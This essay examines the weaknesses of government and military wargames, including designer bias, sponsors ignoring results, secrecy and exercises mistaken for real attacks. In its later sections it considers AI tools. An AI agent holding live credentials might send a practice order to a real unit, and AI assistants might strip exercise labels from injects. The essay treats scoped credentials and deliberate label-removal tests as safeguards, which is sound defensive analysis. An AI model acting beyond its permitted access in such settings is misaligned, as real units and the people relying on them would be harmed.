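Players in a game face no real consequences for their decisions, but this does not seem to make them reckless with nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The players decided against launching, partly to avoid nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

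Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, observes that the historical answer to the question in Pauly's title is an almost unqualified "no". At least in this respect, players therefore behaved as real leaders have, though their reasons could differ. A player may hold back for fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues, while a president who believes missiles are coming has other fears. Historians can look for such differences by comparing the players' reasons with those that leaders gave in real crises.

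The objection that games lack real consequences is stronger when those consequences would have changed the players' decisions. Sigma's players did not have to face voters or the families of dead soldiers, and Ford thought they underestimated both Congress and the public. The objection is much weaker against findings about procedure. If a ministry doesn't have its suppliers' telephone numbers during a game, it will have the same problem in a crisis, even if its staff were calmer in the game than they would be in the crisis.

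### Designers find what they put in

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both built political games about the Cold War in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. A government that had seen only one set of games would have drawn a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about nuclear war.

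Robert Rubel, a retired naval officer who taught at the US Naval War College, argued in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that a game can indicate what might happen but cannot predict or prove it. Every game simplifies war, so an analyst has to ask whether a result comes from the conflict or from the simplification. In SIGMA I-64, for instance, Hanoi's decision to send more troops came from people thinking as an opponent might, but the damage done by each raid depended on the referees.

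Other people can expose assumptions that designers cannot remove themselves. Two teams with different views could write separate scripts on the same question, as RAND's divisions did more or less by accident. If the results agree, they are less likely to be due to the designers' views. If they differ, the sponsor learns which assumption the answer depends on and can ask someone to investigate it.

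### Sponsors choose the lesson

Officials who dislike a result can usually find a flaw in the game. LeMay thought Sigma gave too little weight to airpower. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara complained that it put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president. Millennium Challenge 2002 had a similar problem because the sponsor needed its new concept to succeed.

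Replacing wargames with written estimates would not have solved this problem, because ordinary analysis is just as exposed to influence from the officials running a policy. In early 1963, a draft intelligence estimate on South Vietnam warned of the country's "very great weaknesses". Ford recounts that McCone sent it back with instructions to consult officials who really knew Vietnam, but those officials were running the policy. The final version, issued in April, judged that the situation was improving. Less than four weeks later, riots broke out in Hue, and by November a coup had overthrown the government. McCone later expressed regret.

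A sponsor can make unwelcome results harder to dismiss by writing down before play which result would change the plan. If McNamara had done so in March 1964, he could still have rejected SIGMA I-64, but he would have had to explain why his own criterion no longer applied. Donors can influence an exercise earlier, through the choice of subject. Even if RAND's donors have no say in its findings, a programme funded partly by people worried about rogue AI will probably run more exercises about rogue AI than about faulty procurement software.

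### A vivid story displaces likelier ones

Players who spend two hours fighting rogue AI agents may come away overestimating how likely such agents are. NIPP (2023), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, describes a related problem. Reporters, academics and officials often list reasons why a war might turn nuclear but leave out the reasons for restraint, and repeating these one-sided accounts could bias political leaders. Many crisis scripts have the same fault, because each inject gives players a new reason to escalate and hardly any gives them a reason to stop.

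Designers can correct some of this in the script. For every inject that raises the pressure, they can consider whether a real adversary would also have shown some sign of caution, such as keeping its bombers on the ground or answering the telephone. At the end, the facilitator can ask each player how the crisis would most likely have fizzled out.

These changes do not improve the choice of scenario. A sponsor who can afford four exercises a year could reserve two for dull problems that have already happened somewhere, such as a supplier reporting a fault three months late. Organisers probably hold few such exercises because they attract fewer senior guests and no reporters. A vivid scenario does less harm if its remedies would also help in ordinary cases. Backup systems for hospitals would also be useful after a flood, but electromagnetic pulse weapons to fight an AI agent would be useful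 only if that scenario occurred.

### Secrecy prevents checking

Outsiders could not examine the Sigma games during the war. Kempster's article, which drew on newly declassified documents, appeared 21 years after SIGMA I-64. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) was marked "for official use only". HHS released all 73 pages of the final version in September 2020, after a freedom of information request that May. By then, 13 months had passed since the exercise and the pandemic was well under way.

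Governments have reasonable grounds for keeping exercise reports secret, since a list of weaknesses is useful to an attacker and officials speak more openly when their remarks will stay private. These grounds justify hiding an unrepaired fault, but not how many groups played, what the script told them, or which findings have since been dealt with. HHS eventually released its report in full, so at least by then it saw no need to protect any part of it.

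Independent review is possible even without a full release. METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the event. An auditor with access similar to METR's could read the script and notes of a classified exercise and publish a page stating whether they support the findings. Secrecy also distorts the historical record, because officials are more likely to leak or declassify an exercise that later seems to have predicted events. Organisers could counter this by registering each exercise beforehand, with a date and a one-line question, so that historians can at least count the exercises that are never mentioned again.

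### Mistaking an exercise for an attack

On 9 November 1979, a recorded exercise scenario set off a false alarm that sent American fighters into the air. The alarm was dangerous because it came through real warning channels, though staff had other sources to check it against. Eurasia Review, drawing on an American diplomatic account from the time, notes that commanders recalled the aircraft and that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

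AI planning tools could make such checks less reliable by making one report look like several. Suppose an inject about a missile strike loses its exercise label and passes through three AI assistants in turn, leaving an officer with three documents that agree because they all come from the same fictional event. Suppose also that he first put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, and that such a document is five times as likely to appear if the attack is real. One document raises the probability to 5/(5 + 99), or about 5 per cent. If he mistakes the three for independent reports, he multiplies the odds by five three times and gets 125/(125 + 99), or about 56 per cent.

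AI tools that can act create a more direct danger. If an agent in an exercise has the password for a live messaging system, it might send a practice order to a real unit. Prompting the agent to treat everything as an exercise would not reliably prevent this. Eurasia Review recommends giving such agents credentials that work only for approved purposes and later expire, so that the receiving system rejects anything else. The failure is hypothetical so far. NATO and the US Army have both used AI in recent exercise or planning work, and neither has reported such a breach.

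Rivals can also mistake an exercise for real events. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual steps to prepare for war. A later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared that the exercise concealed a real attack, though it did not establish how widely they shared this fear. Rivals can observe much less of a tabletop discussion than of a rehearsal involving military headquarters, but a leaked inject about an imminent strike could still cause alarm if it had lost its exercise label.

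Organisers can test their safeguards like any other part of a plan. Eurasia Review suggests deliberately removing an exercise label, replaying an old briefing, and sending a simulated order towards a protected system to see what gets through. The ministry could try this on a small scale with inject 1, the report of missing brake parts. After warning its security staff, it would feed an unlabelled copy to the AI tool that summarises its daily messages and see whether anyone asks where the report came from before someone orders more brakes.
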